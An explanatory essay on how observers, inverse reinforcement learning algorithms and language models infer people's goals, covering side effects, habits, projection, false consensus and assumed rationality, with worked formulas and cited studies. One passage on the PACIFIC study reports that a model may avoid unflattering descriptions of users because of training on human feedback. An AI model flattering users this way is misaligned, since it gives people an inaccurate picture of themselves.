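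In another of Rosset's studies, some participants judged whether each of 12 sentences described something intentional, while others judged whether it was pleasant. The first group remembered more of the unintentional acts. Perhaps they first saw those acts as intentional and had to correct themselves, and the extra thought made the acts memorable. But sorting acts by intention could also draw attention to the accidents, even if people have no bias toward seeing acts as intentional.

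The man in the sentence never existed, so neither reading of the fire is correct. The difference between the groups is still a sign of error, because time pressure gives a reader no information about how houses catch fire, and an ideal observer would give the same answer with or without it. The experiment therefore shows that haste pushes judgments towards intention, but it doesn't show that unhurried people see intention too often. The wording may also have contributed, because "he" is the subject of the sentence and readers may associate the subject with someone who acts on purpose.

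### The chairman and the environment

Even when people know exactly what someone wanted, they may call a side effect intentional. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman who approves a new programme to make money. In one, the chairman knows the programme will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care at all about that. Of the people who read this version, 82 per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other, the programme helps the environment and the chairman is just as indifferent, but only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

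In a second story, a lieutenant's order has the side effect of moving soldiers into or out of the line of fire. When the order put soldiers in danger, 77 per cent of people said he did so intentionally, compared with 30 per cent when it took them out of danger. Across both stories, people gave the harmful actor an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful one 1.4 for praise. Other researchers have since found this side-effect effect in several languages and in preschool children.

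Readers knew that the chairman wanted profit. Whether he harmed the environment intentionally is a different question, and philosophers disagreed about it before the experiment. Michael Bratman thought that some side effects are intentional, while Alfred Mele argued that none are, a view he withdrew in response to Knobe's work. So the 82 per cent who said he did aren't clearly wrong. But the chairman's wishes were the same in both stories, so people who call something intentional are not simply reporting what the actor wanted.

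Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested a rival explanation, that people don't literally mean the harm was intentional but say so because denying it would sound like an excuse. If so, people should stop calling the harm intentional once they have another way to condemn the chairman. Consistent with this, Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood (2021) reported that their participants tended to accept a statement that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly and deserved blame.

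In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler objected that people might accept this long statement because they agree with its second half. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which covered every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. People could now condemn the chairman without calling the harm intentional, yet 52 per cent ranked "intentional and blameworthy" first, and only 21 per cent chose "not intentional but blameworthy". In a further study of 250 people, agreement with each statement was about the same whether people saw it alone or with the other three. These results count against the idea that people call the harm intentional only to avoid excusing the chairman.

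In *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, Quillien and German propose that people call a result intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the actor wanted it to happen or not to happen. This explanation doesn't rely on blame. A chairman who cared about the environment would have stopped the harmful programme, so the harm depended on his indifference. The helpful programme would have gone ahead whether he cared or not.

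### What a side effect reveals

Suppose an observer sees the chairman's decision but hasn't heard him say that he doesn't care. The observer can estimate what the chairman values with the formula used to divide the credit between warmth and pay. Suppose also that, compared with doing nothing, the programme brings one unit of profit and does the environment one unit of harm or good. The observer assumes that the weight people give to profit averages zero, and that the weights on profit and the environment each have a standard deviation of 1.

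| Average weight the observer expects people to give the environment | Estimate for the chairman after harm | Estimate after help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

In the first row, the observer also gives profit a weight of 0.34, so it concludes that the chairman who harmed the environment wanted the harm exactly as much as the money. A simple preference model starts from the same average of zero and has no separate category for side effects, so it treats even results the actor did not foresee as wanted, unless the designer leaves those results out.

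The observer in the second row expects people to care about the environment, and infers only that the chairman cares less than most. The harm lowers its estimate of how much he cares by 0.5, while the help raises it by 0.2, because almost anyone would accept a profit that also does good. An observer can therefore learn more about a person's values from a harmful side effect than from a helpful one. This is a good reason to pay more attention to harm when the actor's attitude is unknown, but it doesn't justify the gap between Knobe's two groups, who had already read that the chairman didn't care either way.

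### Coffee, moods and habits

Habits can produce behaviour without a decision, unlike side effects, which at least come from one. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) describes habits as the automatic repetition of behaviour that was often rewarded in the same context. A person can therefore keep doing something after she stops wanting the result.

An experiment with rats shows this more clearly than most human studies can, because the researcher controlled what the animals wanted. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes how the rats learned to press a lever for food, which the researcher then paired with illness, away from the lever. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but rats with much more training continued. An observer who counted presses would conclude that the heavily trained rats still liked the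 food.

People behave similarly in daily life. In *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, Ji and Wood (2007) followed people who bought fast food, watched television news or took the bus. Those with strong habits repeated them even when they had said they intended to do something else, and people acted on their intentions only when their habits were weak.

In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (2022), Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood tested whether people recognise the influence of habit on their behaviour. One of their two studies followed the coffee drinking of 112 American students. According to *Wake up and smell the habit* (Miller, 2022), a news article from the researchers' university, participants rated tiredness about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. The researchers then recorded participants' coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week, and found that habit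 predicted coffee drinking just as well as tiredness did. Offering money for accurate explanations did not remove the error.

This study judges people's explanations by comparing how well tiredness and habit predict behaviour, which may be misleading. If people report their tiredness less reliably than their habits, tiredness will look less important than it is. The other study, an online experiment with 809 adults, avoids this problem because the researchers created the habit themselves. Participants recalled a happy, sad or neutral memory, then practised pressing a left-hand or right-hand key many times. The researchers then asked them to help by doing extra trials, and they answered yes or no with the same keys. People who had practised the key that now meant "no" refused more often than people who had practised both keys equally, yet they were more likely to explain their answers by their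 mood than by habit.

In both studies, people made the same mistake when explaining other people's behaviour. This matters for value inference because observers can infer what someone wants from her supposed mood. An observer who thinks a colleague drinks coffee because she is tired might offer her a nap, which wouldn't change her coffee drinking if it is a habit.

Not everyone accepts that habits bypass goals. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on the review by Wood and colleagues, argues that they dismissed goal-based explanations of habitual behaviour too easily. Someone who heads for her old office out of habit might briefly have the goal of getting to work, and an observer who inferred that goal would be right about that moment. He would still be wrong about what she had planned to do that morning, and an assistant that drove her to the office would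 not help her.

It also matters whether habit determines what a person sets out to do or only how she does it. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *How habitual is everyday life?* that earlier estimates of how common habits are did not single out behaviour that people start out of habit. A driver who changes gear without thinking may have chosen her destination with care, so that habit doesn't mislead anyone about her goal. But an observer can misread her goal if she drove to that destination out of habit.

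### Whether observers allow for habits

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people expect others to act out of habit. They showed 264 adults a map on which someone repeatedly took the shortest route between work and home, until a new shortcut opened. After seeing the old route twice, 94 per cent of participants predicted that the person would take the shortcut. After seeing it eight times, 86 per cent did. In an earlier study by other researchers, most people who had walked through a virtual maze nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later opened. Observers therefore seem to underestimate how habitual other people are, although the two tasks differ and Gershman and colleagues do not settle the question.

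Mentioning habits changed people's predictions. The researchers told 51 people that a commuter called Bob might have formed a habit, and asked how likely he was to take the shortcut after 5 to 100 days of commuting. Their estimates of the probability that he would stick to his old route rose with the number of days and levelled off at about 0.5. The researchers asked another 33 people without using the word "habit", and these estimates hardly depended on the number of days. Hu and colleagues found something similar with menus, where observers also had the right idea but used it only when prompted.

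People did better with a more familiar kind of slip. In another story, a man starts a new job and hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely the wrong way) to 100 (definitely the right way). The average was 83 if his door knobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. With counter-clockwise knobs at home, the average fell to 33 if he was in a hurry and rose to 64 if he hesitated first. Both changes make sense, because habits influence people more when they act quickly.

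The researchers also told 41 people that the man had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a co-worker for the day. If he was used to turning knobs that way, 32 of them attributed it to habit, 8 to an accident and 1 to a wish to trap the co-worker. If he wasn't, 27 attributed it to an accident, 9 to habit and 5 said he had done it on purpose. So with some background and no time limit, few people read a harmful slip as deliberate. The bias Rosset found is probably strongest when observers are rushed or know little about the actor.

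### The walk to the old office

An IRL algorithm based on the Boltzmann formula can explain an act only as leading to something the actor valued or as random noise. Noise can account for an occasional slip, but the algorithm has to attribute anything the actor does regularly to the reward.

Suppose a woman has left her office job and means to go to the shop in the mornings. At the junction, she turns towards the old office out of habit on 8 days out of 10. Taking $\beta = 1$ and writing $R$ for reward, the learner looks for the difference that would make her turn that way 80 per cent of the time:

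$$\sigma(R_{\text{office}} - R_{\text{shop}}) = 0.8, \qquad R_{\text{office}} - R_{\text{shop}} = \log\frac{8}{2} \approx 1.39$$

The learner infers that she values the office 1.39 units more than the shop. Assuming that she chooses more randomly makes this worse, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the inferred difference doubles to 2.77. Even a completely random walker would go the wrong way only half the time, so only a preference for the office can explain the rest. She also went the wrong way without comparing the two places, so her error wasn't a mistake in weighing them up.

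Gershman and colleagues did not propose a formula for inferring goals, but their distinction between habits and plans suggests a simple one. Let $h$ be the probability that habit controls the turn and sends her towards the office. Otherwise, she chooses by the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(\text{office}) = h + (1-h)\,\sigma(R_{\text{office}} - R_{\text{shop}})$$

The same 8 turns out of 10 now support different conclusions, depending on the value of $h$.

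| Assumed probability that habit controls the turn | What the learner infers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Office worth 1.39 more than the shop |
| 0.15 | Office worth 1.18 more |
| 0.5 | Office worth 0.41 more |
| 0.6 | Both worth the same |
| 0.75 | Shop worth 1.39 more than the office |

The second and third values are based roughly on the map experiments. Participants gave the old route a probability of about 0.15 after watching eight trips, and at most about 0.5 when the researchers had mentioned habits. Because the shortcut was clearly better, most of that probability must reflect an expectation of habit. A designer who built people's everyday expectations about habits into the algorithm would still get this woman's goal wrong.

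The learner can't tell from her turns at the junction which row is right. Because habits depend on context, it needs mornings when the context changes but her goal doesn't. Suppose she sometimes starts from a friend's house, where she has no habitual route, and goes to the shop on 8 of 10 such mornings. Without habit, then, she chooses the office 20 per cent of the time, so the shop is worth 1.39 more than the office and $h$ is 0.75. Any method that learns habits and rewards together needs this kind of change in context to tell them apart.

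A longer record of each walk would also help, because a learner that sees only the first turn misses any later correction. If she notices her mistake after a minute and turns back towards the shop, the rest of the walk shows where she meant to go.

Habits grow out of behaviour that was once rewarding. She probably did want to go to the office for years, and the learner has mistaken that old goal for a current one. The error will be small for people whose lives stay the same, and large just after someone changes jobs, moves house or gives up smoking.

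### The side-effect effect in language models

This arithmetic shows what an IRL algorithm without a term for habit would infer, but it isn't an observation of a deployed system. Evidence from language models is thin as well, and the most direct test concerns side effects. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families 80 scenarios, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

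The researchers tested each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the ratings for good and bad side effects largely overlapped. Afterwards, all three models rated bad side effects as more intentional than good ones, as people do, and the difference was largest in Gemma. This seems to conflict with Itzhak and colleagues' finding that biases come mainly from pretraining. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning brings out a pattern the model had already learned from text, or if models that haven't learned to follow instructions are poor at giving ratings.

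Raimondi and colleagues then ran each scenario through the early layers of the pretrained model and let the fine-tuned model finish the calculation. When they switched models at one critical layer, the effect disappeared, which narrows down where the difference arises. However, they measured the effect as the gap between two average ratings, so a model that gave every scenario the same rating would also appear free of bias.

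Like Knobe's participants, the models answered a question about the word "intentionally". Their ratings don't show whether they thought Bill wanted the babies to die. To find out, a researcher would have to ask them about Bill's goals, or ask them to predict what he would do if he could meet the deadline with a harmless gadget.

### Motives inferred from a computer screen

Some newer systems try to infer people's motives from records of everything they do on a computer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, built one because they think AI assistants too often repeat what users already do, even when that behavior goes against the users' needs. A student who keeps asking a chatbot to do her homework may still want to learn the subject.

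The system takes screenshots for several days, and a language model turns them into factual observations, such as which apps a person used. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups observations that repeat or conflict and infers a motivation behind each group. It then does the same with the motivations from different days. For example, it concluded that one participant's productivity tools "signal an intent to work but do not always direct behavior".

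The second model's prompt asks for motivations, which encourages it to find a goal behind any pattern, though it can leave out individual observations. But one important error was of the kind we would expect from Mazar and Wood's results. The system read too much into a participant's unconscious behaviour and concluded that she browsed social media and booked personal appointments when she felt under pressure at work. It also misjudged a student whom it had observed only during her spring break. That error is closer to correspondence bias, because the holiday explained much of what she did.

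Zhao and colleagues checked the inferences by asking the users. Nine people gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, to the inferred motivations and to an earlier system's statements, which were more factual. The inferred motivations averaged 1.30 for accuracy and the factual statements 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance. The inferred motivations averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, and the factual statements averaged −0.37. In a separate test with 12 people, users thought an assistant that used the inferred motivations proposed actions that served their underlying needs better than actions proposed without them (4.60 against 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 7). They found the two sets of actions equally useful for the task.

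These ratings are good evidence that users recognised themselves in the descriptions, but weaker evidence that the descriptions explain habits correctly, because people tend to explain their own habits by feelings. Mazar and Wood's coffee drinkers would probably have agreed with a system's description of them as drinking coffee because they are tired. It would be better to compare the inferred motive with later behaviour, for instance by checking whether someone drinks less coffee on days when she is well rested.

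## Projection: using one's own preferences to guess another's

An observer who knows little about someone can guess what that person wants by asking what she would want in their place. Psychologists call this projection. It often gives the right answer because people are alike in many ways. But observers also seem to overestimate how many others share their tastes, and to read too much into the behaviour of people who don't.

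### The sandwich board

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half of them and "Repent" for the other half. The students could refuse without losing course credit, and 60 per cent agreed. Each student then estimated how many others would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62 per cent on average, and those who had refused estimated 33 per cent, so both groups thought they were in the majority.

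The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who make a choice to think it is more common than people who choose differently do. It can occur even if nobody thinks their own choice is common. A tightrope walker knows that few people would join him, but he probably finds tightrope walking less odd than other people do.

The effect also appeared when 320 students read about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to contest a traffic fine. Students who chose an option estimated that it was more common than students who rejected it did, by an average of 17 percentage points across four stories. The effect was weaker for facts about students' own lives. Differences were in the expected direction for 32 of 34 items, but only 17 were at least marginally reliable, and questions about activities such as playing tennis showed almost no effect. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and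 Kolozsvári, describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall.

Ross and colleagues also asked the students they had asked to wear sandwich boards to judge the character of two people, one who had supposedly agreed to wear the board and one who had supposedly refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed. Their ratings of that person were 140 points from average, summed over eight traits, compared with 107 for the person who refused. Students who had agreed rated the two people about equally far from average, at 120 for the person who agreed and 125 for the person who refused.

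Some difference of this kind follows from the estimates, because a rare act is stronger evidence of an unusual disposition than a common one. An observer who thinks few people would wear the board should therefore infer more about someone who does. To calculate how much more with the donation-jar model, suppose that dispositions average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that the situation's push on a typical student to agree is as strong as each group's estimate implies.

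| Observer | Inferred disposition of someone who agrees | Inferred disposition of someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, and thinks 62% would | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| Refused, and thinks 33% would | 0.54 | −0.27 |

The two observers reason in the same way and differ only in how common they think agreeing is.

### One's own choice as evidence

Ross and colleagues called the effect a bias, and the two groups' estimates of the same population can't both be right. But Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that the groups had different information, because each student knew her own choice, which is a sample of one.

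Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain the argument with an urn of red and blue chips, in which every mixture is equally likely. Someone draws a blue chip. This is more likely to happen if the urn is mostly blue, so she should weight each possible share of blue chips, $p$, by the probability $p$ that it would have produced her chip. For a large urn, the expected share is then

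$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A student who knows nothing else about her peers should likewise expect two thirds of them to choose as she did. Students who agreed to wear the board should therefore estimate that 67 per cent would agree, and those who refused should estimate 33 per cent. Their actual estimates averaged 62 and 33 per cent.

Any one person is more likely to show a common behaviour than a rare one, so any one person's behaviour, including one's own, is evidence of what is common. Dawes (1999) complained that even some professors of psychology fail to see this.

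The defence is weaker for observers who know more. For someone who has seen $k$ blue chips in $n$ draws, the expected share of blue is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A student who already knows what $n$ others chose should therefore let her own choice shift her estimate by only $1/(n+3)$. The shift is 33 points if she knows nobody else's choice, 8 points if she knows ten, and about 4 if she knows twenty. The 17-point gap in the four stories would be right for someone who knew the choices of about three other people. Stanford students had surely met more than three of their peers, but they may never have seen any of them contest a traffic fine.

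### When observers have other evidence

Krueger and Clement therefore tested what happens when people do have other evidence. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and asked what percentage of people had agreed to wear the sign. Students who said they would have agreed gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would have refused. The researchers then told the students to suppose they had met one participant who had agreed, then three, and finally twenty. After twenty, the two groups' estimates should have differed by 4 or 5 points, but they still differed by 15, averaging 67 and 52 per cent. Both averages were also far too low, since the formula gives more than 90 per cent for either group.

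Another 97 students did the same task with chips. After one blue chip, three quarters of them still estimated that 50 per cent of the chips were blue. People who ignore a sample of one chip are probably not using Dawes's reasoning when they treat themselves as a sample of one. Krueger and Clement conclude that people can project by about the right amount for the wrong reason.

A second experiment tested how much weight people give their own answer compared with someone else's. The researchers asked 97 students whether they agreed that criticism hurts them terribly, and showed them the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random. When the two answers conflicted, they should have cancelled out. But students who agreed while the other student disagreed estimated that 59 per cent of people would agree, compared with 47 per cent for students in the opposite position. Overall, students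 gave their own answer more than twice as much weight as the other student's.

Some of this may be reasonable distrust. The students heard the other person's answer only from the experimenters, and a student who would never wear the board might doubt that twenty strangers in a row had agreed to wear it.

Another experiment asked 122 students about real people rather than invented strangers. The students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, then estimated how many adults would agree with each. If they had projected by the right amount, their errors would have been unrelated to their own answers. Instead, they tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they had endorsed. The correlation between their answers and their errors was small, at 0.16, but it did not shrink when the researchers warned students about the bias or showed them the true figure after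 each estimate.

Projection did, however, give the students what little accuracy they had. Their estimates correlated only 0.07 with the true figures, and the correlation fell to 0.01 when the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. An observer who stopped projecting altogether would therefore lose useful evidence.

### Guessing how much someone likes a choice

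An observer who knows what someone chose still has to guess how much they liked it, since a vote for McCain in 2008 might only have been a vote against Obama. Orhun and Urminsky (2013), in *Conditional Projection*, found that observers base this guess on how much they like their own choice. Obama voters who were lukewarm about Obama tended to assume that McCain's voters were lukewarm about McCain.

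In a survey, 351 registered voters rated two candidates from 0 to 10 and guessed how the other side rated them. The more voters liked their own candidate, the more they tended to think the other side liked its candidate, by 0.16 points for each extra point. Voters who gave the candidate they had rejected a higher rating also tended to think the other side rated its rejected candidate higher, by 0.39 points for each extra point. The links were stronger, at 0.46 and 0.52, when 123 people chose between two posters. Few people seemed to notice that they were projecting. When they explained their estimates for those who had picked the other poster, 85 per cent did not relate those estimates to their own preferences or decision process.

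Projection could be good reasoning, since a person's own boredom with two dull posters is evidence that others were bored too. A postcard experiment by Orhun and Urminsky makes that defence harder. They had 89 students choose between two views of their campus, and told a random half that they would have to give reasons. Students who expected to justify their choice gave the postcard they rejected a lower rating than the other students did (4.11 out of 7, compared with 4.80). They also thought that people who had made the opposite choice would give a lower rating to the postcard those people had rejected (3.80, compared with 4.32), although those people had not given reasons. The instruction gave students no information about anyone else, so at least one of the two groups must have been wrong on average. Orhun and Urminsky take no side on whether projection is a bias.

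### Where a machine's preferences could come from

A standard IRL learner can't make this mistake the way people do, because it has no tastes of its own to project onto the person it observes. But its designer chooses the prior and the list of features, and the designer's own tastes can influence those choices.

A projected prior does limited harm. If a designer who loves biscuits assumes that four in five people prefer them to apples, Mia's first choice of an apple raises the probability that she prefers apples to only 0.40, as it did earlier. But a second choice of an apple raises it to 0.65, and a third to 0.83.

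A projected list of features is worse. A designer who eats everything might describe dishes only by spiciness and price. A vegetarian who picks a spicy bean curry over a mild chicken one will then seem to love spice, and the system may offer her spicy lamb. If she chooses a mild vegetable stew over the lamb, the system will lower its estimate of how much she likes spice, or treat one of the choices as noise. It can't infer from any number of meals that she avoids meat, because meat isn't on the list.

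Professionals whose work depends on knowing what other people want project their own preferences onto them. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Furnas and LaPira in which lobbyists' and journalists' perceptions of public opinion reflected their own views. Walter Herzog, Johannes Hattula and Darren Dahl (2021) studied the same tendency in marketing managers, who usually tried to counter it by suppressing their own preferences when predicting what consumers want.

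Dawes's argument does little to justify designers who guess users' preferences from their own. By his formula, five engineers who all prefer biscuits should expect 86 per cent of users to agree with them. But the formula treats the five as a random sample of users, and colleagues at one company tend to resemble each other more than they resemble their customers.

### False consensus in language models

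Language models, by contrast, have something to project. A model that has to choose between two options will often favour one consistently, whether or not it makes sense to call this a preference.

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, gave Ross and colleagues' four stories to four leading models of early 2024. Each model played 40 college students who differed in name, gender and nationality. The researchers had planned to let the models choose, but the answers were too one-sided to compare. GPT-4 chose individual term papers over group ones when playing all 40 students. So the researchers instead told the model which option it had chosen and asked what percentage of people would agree. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model's estimate of an option's support was when it was told it had chosen that option rather than the other.

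| Story | People in 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual or group term paper | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Appearing in a supermarket advert | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Paying or contesting a traffic fine | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Funding the space programme | 8.9 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |
| Average | 17.2 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 7.5 | 13.5 |

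The human figures come from Ross and colleagues. Choi and colleagues give 17.2 for the space story, but that is the human average for all four stories.

The models' average gaps were smaller than people's and varied widely between stories. Dawes's argument also justifies most of them. A student's choice is one observation of what students do, so an observer who knows nothing else can reasonably show a gap of up to 33 points. Only Mixtral's gap on the supermarket story was larger.

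It is doubtful that this was projection, since the researchers had assigned the models their choices. A model might raise its estimate for whichever option the prompt mentions. In a second study, Choi and colleagues added arguments against the assigned choice. In the supermarket story, this reversed the gap for all four models, to −33 points for Mixtral, so their estimates followed the arguments and not the choice. Adding irrelevant text raised Llama 2's gap from 1 point to 37. A useful control would be to tell the models that another student had made the choice. If the gap stayed the same, the models would be treating the choice as ordinary evidence about students, with no extra weight for a choice of their own.

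### Telling projection from ignorance

When a model wrongly predicts that a user shares the majority's taste, it may be projecting its own answer, or it may have no information about people like her. These are easy to confuse because models learn from human text, so their own answers often match the majority's. If a model gave the majority answer to every question, and majorities averaged 70 per cent, its own answers would match an average of 70 per cent of people's answers without any projection.

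A model's own answers sometimes differ from its predictions of other people's answers. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) compares the two for both people and models. One statement was that experience is imperative to run a country. Of 22 people, 19 agreed and 21 believed that others would. For GPT-3.5, a much older model, 95 per cent of answers agreed with the statement, but only 40 per cent predicted that others would agree. This is the reverse of false consensus, though the evidence is from one statement and one model.

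Other failures look more like ignorance than projection. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, had four models predict how willing people in 125 countries think their compatriots are to pay towards climate action. The predictions were accurate to within about 5 percentage points on average, but were worse for poorer countries with less internet access. Missing data would explain that without any projection. They also report that the models capture how people project their own views onto others and underestimate others' support, but a model could predict that people project without projecting anything itself.

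Projection makes groups look too similar, but models can also make the opposite error and describe differences that don't exist. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) asked people and models how various social groups would interpret arbitrary, ambiguous stimuli. People exaggerated real differences between the groups, while models produced differences with no basis in how people had answered.

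In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model that inferred users' personality traits from their stated preferences identified every high score correctly but was right about low scores at most 40 per cent of the time. The paper attributes this to training on human feedback, which may teach a model to avoid unflattering descriptions, such as a preference for routine over new experiences. If the model describes itself in the same flattering terms, the error could be projection, but a tendency to answer "high" would produce the same results. Neuroticism could help separate these explanations, because a low score is the flattering one.

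Answering habits can look like projection. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that putting questions into a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish. A model that favours "yes" or "no" will give matching answers to "Do you agree?" and "Would this user agree?", even if it doesn't use the first answer to reach the second.

Following the postcard experiment, researchers could run a cleaner test by changing a model's own answer without giving it any information about users, then checking whether its predictions about users change too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes one possible way to change the model's answer. Its experiments changed which model a language model took itself to be, and measured how often it then chose the job candidate or technology aligned with that identity. If the model's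 predictions of what a *user* would choose moved in the same direction as its own choices, that would be projection.

The test would also have to exclude errors caused by the description of the user. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), models played users with a stated preference, and that preference also affected choices it should not have. This spillover persisted after ten turns of conversation in all eight models tested. For GPT-5.5, it was 0.92 at that point, and the researchers treat anything above 0.05 as meaningful. It fell to 0.07 when they added to the prompt that the user's other preferences were ordinary. The model was extending the user's known tastes too far rather than substituting its own.

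### Language models as raters

A language model's own choices affect preference learning most directly when it replaces human raters. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), the usual method is to show the model a prompt with two answers and ask which it prefers, as one would ask a person. The developer makes the projection by treating the model's choices as if people had made them, even if the model has no false beliefs about people.

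The result can be badly wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer short answers to long ones, but the model picks the long answer 90 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people's comparisons would put short answers 0.41 points ahead, while the model's would put long answers 2.20 points ahead.

Human raters have biases too, but they don't all have the same ones. The behavioural-science blog Data Colada describes a study in which people estimated how many others buy various groceries. For every product, buyers gave higher estimates than non-buyers. Yet the average of everyone's estimates correlated 0.95 with actual purchases, because the two groups erred in opposite directions. When a single language model rates a million comparisons, its errors cancel out much less, and having it play many different people may not fix this. One in five students in Ross and colleagues' study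 voted for group term papers, but when GPT-4 played 40 characters, none of them did.

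## Assumed rationality: reading mistakes as preferences

An observer who doesn't project his own tastes onto another person can still misread her goals by assuming that she chose well. Suppose a woman pays $1 for a lottery ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $500. The ticket pays out 50 cents on average, so she loses an average of 50 cents. If the observer assumes that she knows this and chooses sensibly, he will conclude that she gets at least 50 cents' worth of enjoyment from gambling. But she may get no pleasure from it and instead treat small chances as larger than they are. If 1 in 1,000 feels to her like 1 in 250, the ticket seems to be worth $2.

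The two explanations call for different help. An assistant that thought she enjoyed gambling might buy her more tickets, when it would do better to explain the odds. Her purchase shows only that

$$g + 500w > 1$$

where $g$ is her enjoyment of the gamble in dollars and $w$ is the weight she gives to the chance of winning. If $w$ is the true 0.001, $g$ must be more than 0.50. If $w$ is above 0.002, $g$ can be zero. A different ticket would help to separate the two. Suppose $1 also buys a 1-in-10 chance of $5, which again loses 50 cents on average. Someone who enjoys gambling of any kind should buy this ticket too. Someone who only overrates very small chances should refuse, because she would have to see a 1-in-10 chance as more than 1 in 5 to want it.

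The Boltzmann formula allows for random mistakes, but this mistake isn't random. With $\beta = 1$ and rewards in dollars, a woman who places no value on gambling itself would buy the first ticket 38 per cent of the time. If she buys it nine weeks out of ten, an IRL algorithm must assign the gamble itself a value of about $2.70 to her.

### How rational people expect others to be

The most direct evidence that people expect too much rationality comes from David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich (2006), whose findings Liu and colleagues summarise. People predicted that others would choose between gambles more risk-neutrally than they did themselves. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payout, so she would never buy the lottery ticket. People expected others to seek and avoid risk in the same situations as they did, but less strongly. Observers therefore seem to know which way people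 depart from risk neutrality, but to underestimate how far. This needn't come from a belief that others are rational, though, because an observer who is unsure how someone feels about risk has good reason to guess somewhere in the middle.

Researchers also cite less direct evidence for the claim. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, found that children's inferences about what other people like match a simple economic model of choice, much as the students' rankings of the candy cards did. This match shows that observers expect people to choose roughly what they like, and people mostly do. To show that observers overestimate how closely choices follow preferences, a study must also measure how the people being judged actually choose, which the candy-card study didn't do.

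Observers in Jern and colleagues' third experiment didn't expect perfect choices, but they may have been allowing for hidden reasons rather than for mistakes. Jern and colleagues mention calories, a wish for variety and a reluctance to waste food as possible reasons. They suspect that people would not expect as much randomness in a choice between $10 and $20.

A guessing game gives clearer evidence that people expect others to reason imperfectly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all the players reasoned perfectly and expected the same of each other, they would all pick 0. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people playing such a game picked lower numbers against language models than against other people. Players who had worked out the best strategy for a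 two-player version were especially likely to do this. They understood the game and still picked higher numbers against people, so they evidently did not take human rationality for granted.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Observers can also recognise particular kinds of mistake, and an algorithm can do the same if its designer builds those mistakes into the forward model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict her smoking well and still be wrong about what she values.

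They represent temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. If $k = 1$ and each step is a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44, and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the larger sum looks better from a distance. A person who discounts like this will plan to wait for the $110 and change her mind when the thirtieth day comes.

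In the researchers' main scenario, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but on the way she passes a donut store and goes in there instead. This looks like a mistake whatever she wanted, because an identical donut store was closer to where she started. To see how temptation explains it, suppose that donuts are worth 4 to her, a meal at the cafe is worth 10, and $k = 1$.

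| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value at the door of the second donut store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 3 | 1.00 | |
| Second donut store | 4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 6 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| Cafe by a longer route | 8 | 1.11 | |

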